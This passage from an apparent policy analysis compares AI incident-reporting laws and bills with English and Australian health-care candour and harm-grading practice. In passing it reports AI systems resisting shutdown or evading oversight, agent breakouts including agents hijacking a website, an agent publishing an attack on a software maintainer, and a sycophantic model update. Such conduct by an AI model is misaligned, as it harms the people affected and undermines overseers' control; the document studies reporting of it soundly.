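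New York also moved towards confirmed harm. An earlier State Senate text covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face hack would probably have met that test. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that usually favours light regulation. AEI regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

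Two bills in Congress would create national reporting duties. One is Representative Nathaniel Moran's, which PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered when it was introduced in June. Despite its title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) mostly lists behaviours and capabilities rather than harms. Developers would report models that try to evade oversight or resist shutdown, thefts of model weights, and capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons. They would also report the ability to speed up AI research, if it could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

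The bill also covers near misses, but only those in which luck prevented grave harm. A company wouldn't have to report under that clause if its own safeguards stopped the harm. Like the narrow view, the bill limits reports to matters of national security and public safety, but it doesn't require harm to have occurred.

Moran's bill also deals with companies' fear of incriminating themselves. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer, and governments couldn't use its contents to regulate or penalise the developer. Governments could still use it to respond to a danger and to enforce the reporting duty, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues. Someone who sued over the harm would have to get the evidence elsewhere. This protects a company more than the apology rule in Regulation 20 does, and a person harmed by a model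 might reasonably resent it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* starts from the same four categories as SB 53, but developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model even if no one died or was injured. They would have 72 hours to report. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Act would also override the states' own incident reporting rules.

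Its sponsors still present it as a narrow law. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte promises "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", and Representative Scott Franklin describes a targeted approach that covers only a handful of companies. They consider it narrow because it regulates few companies and focuses on catastrophic risk, not because it limits reporting to incidents in which someone has been hurt.

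Neither bill seems close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan lists no later action (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Psychological harm | Duty to tell the person harmed |
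|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Any outcome in Article 3(49) | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authority | Serious psychological disease, under the draft guidance | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Any outcome in Article 3(49); the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Serious mental harm, within 15 days | None |
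| SB 53 (California) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | Apparently outside "bodily injury" | None |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | Apparently outside "bodily injury" | None |
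| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous behaviours and capabilities, theft of weights, some near misses | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | Secretary of Commerce | Not mentioned | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As SB 53, but with no injury needed for stolen weights or loss of control | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Not mentioned in the definition | None apparent |

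Only the EU's rules clearly cover psychological harm to one person. The biggest difference from English health care, shown in the last column, is that a developer could comply with all of these rules without speaking to the person its model harmed.

### What developers have reported

The public can't tell how many reports developers have filed. According to CalMatters, nobody can obtain SB 53 incident reports through a public records request. The state can share them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with parts removed. New York's law has a similar exemption, and the EU's confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office. California's emergency office must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, and New York's new office must do so a year later.

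At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A narrow law makes compliance hard to judge, because an absence of reports could mean either that no incident has met the threshold or that companies have failed to report.

The public learns about AI incidents mainly through voluntary disclosure and journalism. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face hack, and a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web, and none of these incidents triggered SB 53. In an earlier incident in May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI hadn't disclosed this before Reuters reported it.

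In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, reviewed company policies and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those of its second safety level. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. Both commitments depend on what a model can do, so neither would apply if a user became ill after talking to a less capable model.

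Four of the companies had also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other. That agreement covers national security and public safety, but its categories don't include harm to an individual user's mental health. A different kind of rule requires the Chinese developers in the review to report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities.

OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalating them. Its example was a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. It withdrew the update worldwide and published an explanation. So at least one frontier developer has treated a problem with a chatbot's manner as an incident, even though the EU's definition would make the fault reportable only if it had led to one of the listed harms, and SB 53 probably wouldn't require a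 report at all.

### Does moderate harm escape?

Under all of these rules, a company would probably not have to report the case of the user who was frightened for five weeks but never saw a doctor. Supporters of a narrow duty have several possible replies, of varying strength.

One argument for requiring reports only of serious outcomes is that the same fault often causes both serious and moderate harm. If a chatbot reinforces delusions, some users may lose sleep while one ends up in hospital. The hospital case triggers a report, the investigation finds the cause, and the fix helps everyone. The EU's code supports this argument because it requires the final report to include the root cause and any related patterns. But the argument fails if a fault makes thousands of people miserable and puts nobody in hospital, or if the company never hears about the hospital case.

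The Commission's draft guidance partly addresses the problem of moderate harm to many people. A footnote says that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale and scope of the harm. A regulator could argue that moderate distress in 10,000 people is collectively serious. That reading would stretch Article 3(49), which refers to serious harm to "a person's health", and a developer could reasonably dispute it.

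Supporters can also argue that companies fix many lesser problems without a legal duty, as OpenAI did with the flattering update. But that fault was plain to anyone who used the model, and distress that builds up in private over a month is much less likely to attract public complaints.

The best reply from supporters of narrow reporting is that it is compatible with a broad duty of candour, since the two duties are separate in English health care. A regulator could require reports only of deaths, hospital admissions and major failures, while the company still owed an explanation and an apology to everyone who suffered moderate harm. No legislature has yet combined narrow reporting with a broad duty of candour for AI.

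This reply doesn't justify excluding psychological harm from the list of serious outcomes. The case for a short list is that grave outcomes are easy to verify. A psychiatric admission leaves hospital records, just as a broken leg does, and a company can check one as easily as the other once someone reports it. California and New York limit their injury tests to bodily injury, which leaves out harm that is severe and easy to prove. They could add involuntary admission, or any hospital stay for a mental illness, without requiring developers to assess anyone's state of mind.

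## The case for triggers that do not depend on one person's injury

Clinical grading and a short list of grave outcomes both make reporting depend mainly on how badly someone was hurt. Supporters of a third view think this misses the AI incidents that matter most. For example, a developer may notice that someone has copied its model's weights, but it will probably never see the people the thief later harms. A chatbot can also harm many people slightly, without harming any one of them enough to meet a reporting threshold.

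*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this view. To work out when an AI incident in one country should involve other countries, it compares the AI laws in Europe and California with incident rules in fields such as public health, banking and nuclear safety, and narrows 27 possible considerations to eight criteria.

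### Eight criteria

An assessor works through the criteria in order until one determines the outcome. "Escalate" means an international response is needed, "alert" means passing on a warning or offering help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Discard if it clearly did not; if in doubt, continue and investigate |
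| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Discard if not, although the framework proposes no exclusions |
| 3. Has one of three especially dangerous events happened? | Escalate at once if so |
| 4. Is the incident part of a wider pattern? | If so, assess the combined harm of the group |
| 5. Has harm of a recognised type reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate if so |
| 6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? | Escalate if so; alert in some milder cases |
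| 7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate if so |
| 8. Was there a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, from a fault that other AI systems may share? | Alert if so; otherwise discard |

Near misses come last and can lead only to an alert. The assessor also has to grade the harm that was avoided, which NHS staff must not do. The incident in which Anthropic's model submitted visa applications by mistake would probably be discarded, because even processing them would hardly have caused level 4 harm. However, the criteria were built for international escalation, so a national regulator might still want a report of a discarded incident.

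### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten publicly reported incidents. They escalated five, put two on alert and discarded three.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Harm in many countries |
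| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, with some deaths reported | Escalate | Harm across borders, some of it irreversible |
| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Combined harm at level 4 or 5 |
| A linked network filled websites with propaganda for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Harm at level 4 or 5 |
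| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if repeated on a large scale |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
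| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user's violent conversations before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not among the causes |

The results show how the criteria work, but not how often real incidents would need escalating. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases for variety and to test difficult points, and they relied on public accounts, some of which outsiders couldn't check. Two of the cases also overlap, because the propaganda network is part of the Russian campaign in the row above it.

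The assessors discarded the military incident because of its domain, although they thought it might be the most severe of the ten. This is inconsistent with the proposed second criterion, which excludes no domains. The assessors suggest that such cases should at least be recorded and referred elsewhere.

### Why two cases stayed at level 3

The five-level scale runs from negligible through minor, substantial and severe to catastrophic. It comes from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that uses a language model to rate entries in the AI Incident Database. The original version, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), rated ten types of harm separately. These included physical harm, financial loss, loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms, but not psychological harm.

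In January 2026, Grok users were creating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, and regulators in 12 jurisdictions opened investigations. TIME reports that xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing. Yet Gomez and colleagues rated both this harm and the psychological harm linked to chatbots no higher than level 3 in any category.

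They give two main reasons. First, the tests for level 4 describe tangible outcomes, so distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity have no obvious place on the scale. Second, the scale has no way to combine categories, so a case that scores 3 for privacy, for rights and for toxic content still scores 3 overall. Adding the scores wouldn't be a simple fix, because Mylius does not claim that the levels are equivalent across categories.

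Both cases were escalated only because the harm had crossed borders. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity test is "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. Their sixth criterion is a poor substitute for a severity scale, because it allows escalation of any harm confirmed in two countries, however slight.

The level 3 rating for the psychological case is doubtful, because the scale lists death under level 5 and the case includes reported deaths. A summary of the results elsewhere in the paper gives the same case a combined severity of 4. The difference may reflect uncertainty about whether chatbots caused the deaths, but the paper doesn't explain it.

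Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might reach different results, and a small trial in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* supports their caution. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement of that size matters if one severity level decides whether governments hear about an incident.

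MIT has since filled part of the gap. The current scale in its *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 categories, including new ones for psychological harm and for child sexual exploitation and abuse. It still rates incidents one at a time, and MIT says it doesn't capture diffuse harm that builds up across many events. The NHS psychological scale doesn't share the earlier MIT scale's fault of lacking a category for psychological harm, but any scale that grades single incidents has trouble with harm that accumulates.

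### Triggers before anyone is harmed

Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event immediately, without waiting for evidence of harm:

- a model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone takes the weights of a model that could greatly help people do harm, and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained;
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system or a network of AI agents.

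The model for these triggers is the World Health Organization's list of diseases that countries must always report. They must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, however ill the patient is. For other outbreaks, officials consider whether the event is serious, is unusual, may spread internationally or may lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, they must notify the organisation within 24 hours, even if they have not confirmed the cause.

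According to Gomez and colleagues, an immediate trigger is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Stolen model weights meet all three conditions. The developer knows about the theft, and the police or a hospital may later see a victim, but neither can connect the two. California and New York require developers to report stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured, so a developer may never learn that it has to file a report.

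This is the strongest part of the case against relying on injury, but the ten incidents barely test it. None met an immediate trigger as it actually happened. The ricin plot would have met one in a hypothetical variation where investigators confirmed that AI gave expert help.

AI developers would also find their list harder to apply than doctors find theirs. A laboratory can usually confirm smallpox, but experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was "expert-level". Loss of control is also hard to judge. The assessors thought the agent that attacked the software maintainer didn't meet this trigger because its developer could still intervene. Yet nobody had identified who was running the agent or which model it used. By the assessors' reasoning, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face hack under this trigger if it could have shut its agents down at any time.

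### Grouping incidents with one cause

For small harms that add up, Gomez and colleagues borrow from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology failures in financial firms. A firm must report major incidents, judged by measures such as the number of customers affected, the length of the disruption and the cost. It must also check every month for smaller incidents that seem to share a root cause. If such incidents within a six-month period would together count as major, the firm must treat them as one major incident.

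Suppose a faulty update causes four outages at a bank over three months, each affecting a different 30,000 customers. No single outage passes DORA's threshold of 100,000 customers, but together they affect 120,000.

Gomez and colleagues would group AI incidents in three ways, with a different time limit for each:

| Shared cause | Example | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same model, training data or software component | About 30 days |
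| Context | Companion chatbots that draw users in through similar designs | About 60 days |
| Capability | Different models that all flatter users or invent facts | About 90 days |

A developer working alone can usually find only the technical groups. The other two kinds often involve several companies, so a central body would have to collect and compare their records. The time limits may also be too short. Investigators connected the parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, and the framework has no way to reopen a group once its time limit has passed.

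Grouping would show the scale of the harm in the Grok case, which assessing each image separately hides. The NHS has a similar weakness, because staff need to grade only the worst-affected patient once an incident involves more than ten. But grouping also requires a judgement that the DORA thresholds avoid. A bank can count customers, while a regulator would have to decide how many people living in fear for five weeks are as serious as one person in hospital. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons involve value judgements, and they don't propose a ratio.

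Someone also has to record the smaller incidents before anyone can group them. A company that records only deaths and hospital admissions would have no smaller incidents to group. The third view therefore depends on something like clinical grading, which produces a record even when the harm is low.

### Tolerances for standing conditions

Some harm is a standing condition, meaning that it continues across a large population with no distinct start, end or single event. For example, at any time a small share of a popular chatbot's users will be in distress that the chatbot may be making worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates of how common warning signs of this are. Gomez and Machado also count fake sexual images as a standing harm in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a short summary of the research.

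The eight criteria don't work well here. A chatbot used worldwide will always be causing some harm in more than one country, so it would always meet the sixth criterion. Governments would then either treat that as a constant emergency or learn to ignore it, and either way they could miss a real deterioration.

Banking offers an example of a trigger that does not depend on one person's injury. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every week, so supervisors compare losses with a baseline and step in when losses exceed a tolerance, a limit set in advance, rather than treating each theft as a crisis. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

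A tolerance for a companion chatbot might work as follows, using invented numbers. The company's monitoring normally flags 20 in every 100,000 users each week for signs of a mental health crisis. The regulator permits a rise of 25%, so the tolerance is 25 per 100,000. The company must report when the rate has been above 25 for two weeks in a row.

| Week | Active users | Flagged users | Rate per 100,000 | Position |
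|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 million | 2,000 | 20 | At the baseline |
| 2 | 12.0 million | 2,520 | 21 | Within the tolerance |
| 3 | 12.0 million | 3,120 | 26 | Above it for one week |
| 4 | 12.0 million | 2,880 | 24 | Within the tolerance again |
| 5 | 12.5 million | 3,375 | 27 | Above it for one week |
| 6 | 12.5 million | 3,500 | 28 | Above it for two weeks; **report due** |

The report is due at the end of week 6. The two-week rule prevents a report in week 3, when the rise might have been chance. The number of flagged users grew by 26% between weeks 1 and 2, mainly because the app had become more popular, which is why the trigger uses a rate.

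The baseline should not simply follow recent rates. If the company compared each week with the average of the previous 12, a rate that rose by 2% a week would almost triple in a year without ever being more than about 14% above its baseline. With a fixed baseline, the company would notice the same rise within about three months.

Public incident databases can't supply a baseline. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that incident counts reflect the number of systems in use, delays in reporting and media attention as well as the true rate of harm. When they used the AI Incident Database alone to infer trends in self-driving car incidents, the results agreed with California's compulsory reports at little better than chance.

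Developers would therefore have to supply the figures. Gomez and colleagues say that before anyone can set a tolerance, companies must agree on categories of harm and then monitor them continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. Until companies take these steps, each developer in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

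Even a tolerance that works is uncomfortable, because it means treating 2,000 flagged users a week as acceptable, or at least as unremarkable. It also does nothing for individuals. The report in week 6 might help the regulator find a faulty update, but it wouldn't oblige the company to explain anything to the 3,500 people it had flagged.

### Adjusting severity for vulnerable people

The same output can harm some people much more than others. A chatbot that agrees with a strange belief may amuse one user and worsen another's psychosis. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the severity of an incident when it affects vulnerable people, such as children or users with signs of mental illness. In the Grok case, a separate analysis by AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the images it recovered showed minors in sexual activities. On the MIT scale, this was rated at the same level as harm to adults.

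Developers already predict users' ages and look for signs of crisis. Under the proposal, they would also use this information when assessing incidents, and would treat harm involving a flagged account as more serious.

This wouldn't help the children in the Grok images, who may have had no account to flag. For them, a separate category like the one MIT has added seems more useful. The proposal could also discourage companies from looking for vulnerable users, because every flag might bring them closer to a compulsory report.

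The NHS scales don't need this adjustment because staff grade the effect on the particular patient. If an incident hurts a frail person more, the grade is already higher, and raising it again would count their frailty twice. The adjustment makes most sense where a company knows something about the user but can't find out what happened to them.

### The reply from clinical reporting

Supporters of clinical grading can fairly say that health care reporting doesn't always require an injury either. LFPSE already includes a question about grave risks in the next two weeks, and providers must tell the CQC about some events that have hurt nobody. An AI scheme could keep grades for harm to people and add a separate duty to report dangers, without the two-week limit.

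Nuclear safety already uses a reporting trigger alongside a separate severity grade. A country must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of an accident if radiation could cross a border, however severe the accident is at home. Countries use a separate seven-level scale to tell the public how serious the accident was.

Few NHS staff used the separate record type for risks, which also suggests that a general invitation to report them isn't enough. A short list of events that developers must always report would leave less to individual judgement. A tolerance would be a bigger addition, because the duty would arise when a rate exceeded it, whether or not a member of staff had noticed and recorded anything.

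With both systems in place, the company would owe an explanation to the user who was frightened for five weeks, because the harm was moderate. That user might also be one of the 3,500 flagged users, a number large enough to require a report to the regulator.

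## Whether people grade harm consistently when a legal duty depends on it

Two employees of an AI company could read the same complaint from the frightened chatbot user and grade the harm differently. If a grade of moderate triggered a legal duty, the company would have to contact the user and the regulator under one employee's grade but could close the file under the other's. A legal duty that depends on a grade therefore works only if graders mostly agree and don't choose a lower grade to avoid the work that follows. Health care offers a good deal of evidence on whether graders agree, but less on whether they grade honestly.

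### Several graders, one incident

In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals to grade nine written scenarios on seven levels, from a near miss to an event that may have contributed to a death. The nurses often disagreed. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 chose "moderate", 66 chose "severe" and 103 chose the highest level.

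Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two of the Korean nurses picked at random would have chosen the same level about 36% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. Their agreement was therefore 16 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 80, which gives a kappa of about 0.2. Researchers conventionally call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

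The nurses agreed slightly more on how long the harm would last (kappa 0.28), although they only had to say whether it would last more than a year. In two scenarios, about half of them answered "unknown". A test based on 28 days of distress would require a more precise prediction.

Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. Nearly all the nurses had received some training in patient safety, but only 63% had learned the grading criteria and only 14% had discussed cases. Experience may also help, since they cite an American study in which agreement among quality, risk and safety managers reached 0.45. But Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015), in *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, had nurses at an American cancer centre score ten scenarios, and found enough inconsistency to doubt whether the centre's records showed the true severity of harm.

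Small research teams grade more consistently. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers graded the harm in 101 patient-reported incidents and reached 0.63 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* (Hope, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.79 between two researchers who graded incidents with injectable medicines for dying patients. Such pairs work from detailed definitions and can discuss difficult cases, so their scores are closer to the best achievable than to what staff on a busy ward would reach. The two reviewers in MIT's small trial on AI incidents reached 0.31, which is between the scores of the Korean nurses and the American managers.

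A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a review in which GPs searched the health records of 7,147 prisoners for avoidable harm and found 247 cases. Two GPs reading the same record agreed 92.9% of the time on whether it showed any, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.12. Two reviewers who each flagged 4% of the records at random would agree about 92% of the time, because both would leave most records unflagged. Most chatbot conversations are presumably harmless too, so a regulator shouldn't treat 93% agreement between a company's reviewers as good evidence that they identify harm consistently.

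### Agreement at the threshold

For the duty of candour to work, graders only need to agree on whether the harm was at least moderate. If one nurse grades a patient's harm "moderate" and another grades it "severe", both would still tell the patient. Lee and colleagues didn't analyse agreement at this threshold, but they published how many nurses chose each level, which is enough to calculate it.

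| Scenario | Nurses who chose moderate or worse |
|---|---|
| Surgery on the wrong site | 99% |
| Body part cut during surgery | 99% |
| Mislabelled specimen | 98% |
| Abdominal infection | 90% |
| Allergy to a contrast agent | 89% |
| Medication overdose | 43% |
| Medication given by the wrong route | 35% |
| Problem with a chest drain | 32% |
| Medication given at the wrong time | 9% |

On this yes-or-no question, two nurses picked at random would agree about 78% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.50, much higher than 0.21. Nearly all the nurses gave the same answer in six of the nine scenarios. In the other three, whether the hospital told the patient would depend heavily on who was on duty. "Moderate" on the Korean scale means temporary harm that needed some intervention, which is close but not identical to the English meaning.

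These figures are better for clinical grading than the overall kappa suggests, because graders would seldom miss serious cases. They are less reassuring for the chatbot user, whose five weeks of distress and one GP visit could receive either of two grades under the NHS definitions. Lee and colleagues' scenarios were also almost entirely about physical harm. Graders could easily agree less about distress, and NHS England still has too little confidence in its psychological harm grades to publish them.

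### What a change of system does to the grades

Recorded harm rose after the move from the NRLS to LFPSE, although real harm probably didn't. According to NHS England, incidents graded moderate or worse rose from about 7,400 to 14,100 a month, while those graded "none" rose by 3%. Under a legal duty that started at moderate harm, staff would have had to contact nearly twice as many patients.

It is unclear whether the new definitions were the cause, because too much else changed at the same time, including the mix of organisations recording incidents. Fatal incidents rose by more than any other grade. Staff rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, so clearer wording about severity can't explain much of that rise. They may have become more likely to think that an incident contributed to a death, or may have chosen the wrong option more often.

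The comparison also cannot show which system's grades were more accurate. To isolate the effect of the wording, NHS England would need the same staff to grade the same incidents under both sets of definitions. A regulator of AI companies should run that test before it revises a severity scale. Otherwise, it might attribute a shift in grades to the models when the new wording caused it.

### What staff and patients told the health department

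In 2024 the DHSC asked the public how well the duty of candour was working and received 261 responses. Only 23% of respondents said that providers comply with the duty correctly when a notifiable safety incident occurs. The table gives the percentage of each group that agreed with three statements.

| Respondents | Number | Providers comply correctly | The harm thresholds are clear or well understood | Providers categorise and record incidents correctly |
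|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health or care professionals | 94 | 39% | 25% | 31% |
| Organisations | 54 | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Individuals giving personal views | 34 | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| Patients or service users | 48 | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| Family members and carers | 31 | 0% | 11% | 7% |

The respondents chose to take part, and people with a grievance had more reason to. Many also seem to have confused the organisation's duty with the separate professional duty of doctors and nurses. The 23% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often providers comply. The gap between patients and professionals is just as hard to interpret, since the two groups were probably thinking of different incidents. At its widest, 94% of patients but only 27% of professionals disagreed that providers engage meaningfully and compassionately with the people affected.

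The professionals' answers about the thresholds are harder to dismiss because professionals have to apply them. Only a quarter found the thresholds clear, and 53% disagreed that they were. Some pointed to the mismatch between Regulation 20 and LFPSE. Others said that opinions differ on what "moderate harm" means, or that a clinician who sees only part of a patient's treatment may not know enough to judge. An AI company's staff would usually have even less information about the person harmed.

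The Royal College of Surgeons of England supported starting the duty at moderate harm, but warned in its *RCS Position on Duty of Candour* that clinicians and patients may understand "moderate" differently.

### Harm that nobody records

An incident can't be graded if nobody records it. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had noticed harm that its own earlier review had found in patients' care, and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 harmful events were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Of the missing events, 46% weren't recorded because staff hadn't thought of them as harm.

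Harm often goes unreported even when reporting is mandatory. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured to an outside authority, but reported only five. Fifteen is a small number, but a larger study, listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page, found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put the resident in hospital. Such falls are among the easiest harms to verify, so limiting the duty to clear outcomes wouldn't guarantee reliable reporting.

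Staff report other incidents but give them the wrong grade. Hope and colleagues examined 388 reports that staff in England and Wales had graded "no harm" under the NRLS. In 107 of them (28%), the written description included harm to the patient or family, and 43 of these mentioned psychological harm. The researchers regraded 94 as low harm, 12 as moderate harm and one as death. In that last case, a nurse had given a dying patient ten times the prescribed dose of an antipsychotic drug, and the researchers judged that it had hastened the death.

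Some of the 107 incidents were regraded because the rules differed. Hope and colleagues counted relatives' distress as harm, and they note that the NRLS definitions of harm did not explicitly include psychological harm, although staff had supporting guidance on how to grade it. Most of the regraded incidents would still have fallen below the duty of candour's threshold of moderate harm. At that threshold, the error rate was 13 in 388, or about 3%. That rate is modest, but staff graded so many incidents "no harm" that 3% of them would still involve many people.

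### Lower grades to avoid the duty

None of these studies shows that anyone chose a grade dishonestly. The best evidence on whether people do comes from the Australian state of Victoria, which introduced a legal duty of candour for moderate and severe harm in 2022. The duty requires a written account, an apology and a description of how the service will prevent a recurrence, all within strict time limits. Harrison, Adams and colleagues surveyed 170 health service staff and interviewed 25 of them for *Benefits and challenges of implementing statutory duty of candour in Victoria, Australia* (2025).

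Staff described pressure not to classify an event as serious, because that would trigger the full procedure. One wrote that some organisations blur the rules so they can have a simpler conversation with the patient instead. These remarks show that some people downgrade events to avoid the duty, but not how often they do.

Honest disagreement was common too. Some services considered only the incidents with the most severe codes, while one read every incident, up to 1,800 a month. Some applied the duty according to how badly the patient was harmed, while others applied it only if the organisation was at fault. One interviewee said a decision "can be 50/50 in a room full of people".

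Two-thirds of the staff who answered said that services comply correctly with the duty. Patients were less positive in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour*, a survey from the same state. Half of those who had been through an adverse event thought staff had not been open about it, and 55% said nobody had held a meeting with them afterwards.

### Weak enforcement in England

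A provider tempted to downgrade an incident will consider the chance of getting caught, which seems low in England. The legal review *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* reports that by 2018 the CQC had taken 15 actions against NHS trusts over the duty and 90 against primary care and private providers. Most of the early actions seem to have been notices requiring better staff training. The review also found that the CQC had no specific method for monitoring compliance and checked it during ordinary inspections.

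From 2019 to 2022 the CQC issued 17 fixed penalties for failures of candour, totalling £21,250. Fourteen of them appear to have gone to just two trusts, Bradford and Royal Cornwall. In the first prosecution, University Hospitals Plymouth was fined £1,600, plus costs of nearly £11,000. Sums like these would be negligible to a big AI company. In the health department's 2024 exercise, 52% of respondents thought the CQC's enforcement had been inadequate, although some said they might not have heard about it.

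The Plymouth case was partly about classification. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the trust had a candour policy but didn't record the death as a notifiable safety incident because the patient had died of a recognised complication. That was a mistake, and it meant nobody followed the policy. A death can therefore be missed when staff decide whether it counts as an incident, before anyone grades the harm.

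### What other industries have learned

Health care isn't unusual in this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. It doesn't weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, so it is more useful for designing a scheme than for deciding whether to have one.

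Compulsory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. There is some evidence that it changes behaviour. When American states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%.

Vague thresholds undermine these gains. US car makers who had to hand over documents about safety defects denied that the faults were defects or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults that the regulator had identified. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the key. After states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. A reluctant company could dispute what counts as "moderate psychological harm" at least as easily as what counts as a "safety defect".

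Wei and Heim recommend voluntary reporting channels alongside the compulsory one, including for near misses, because severe events are too rare for an industry to learn everything it needs from them. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Writers on safety largely agree that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

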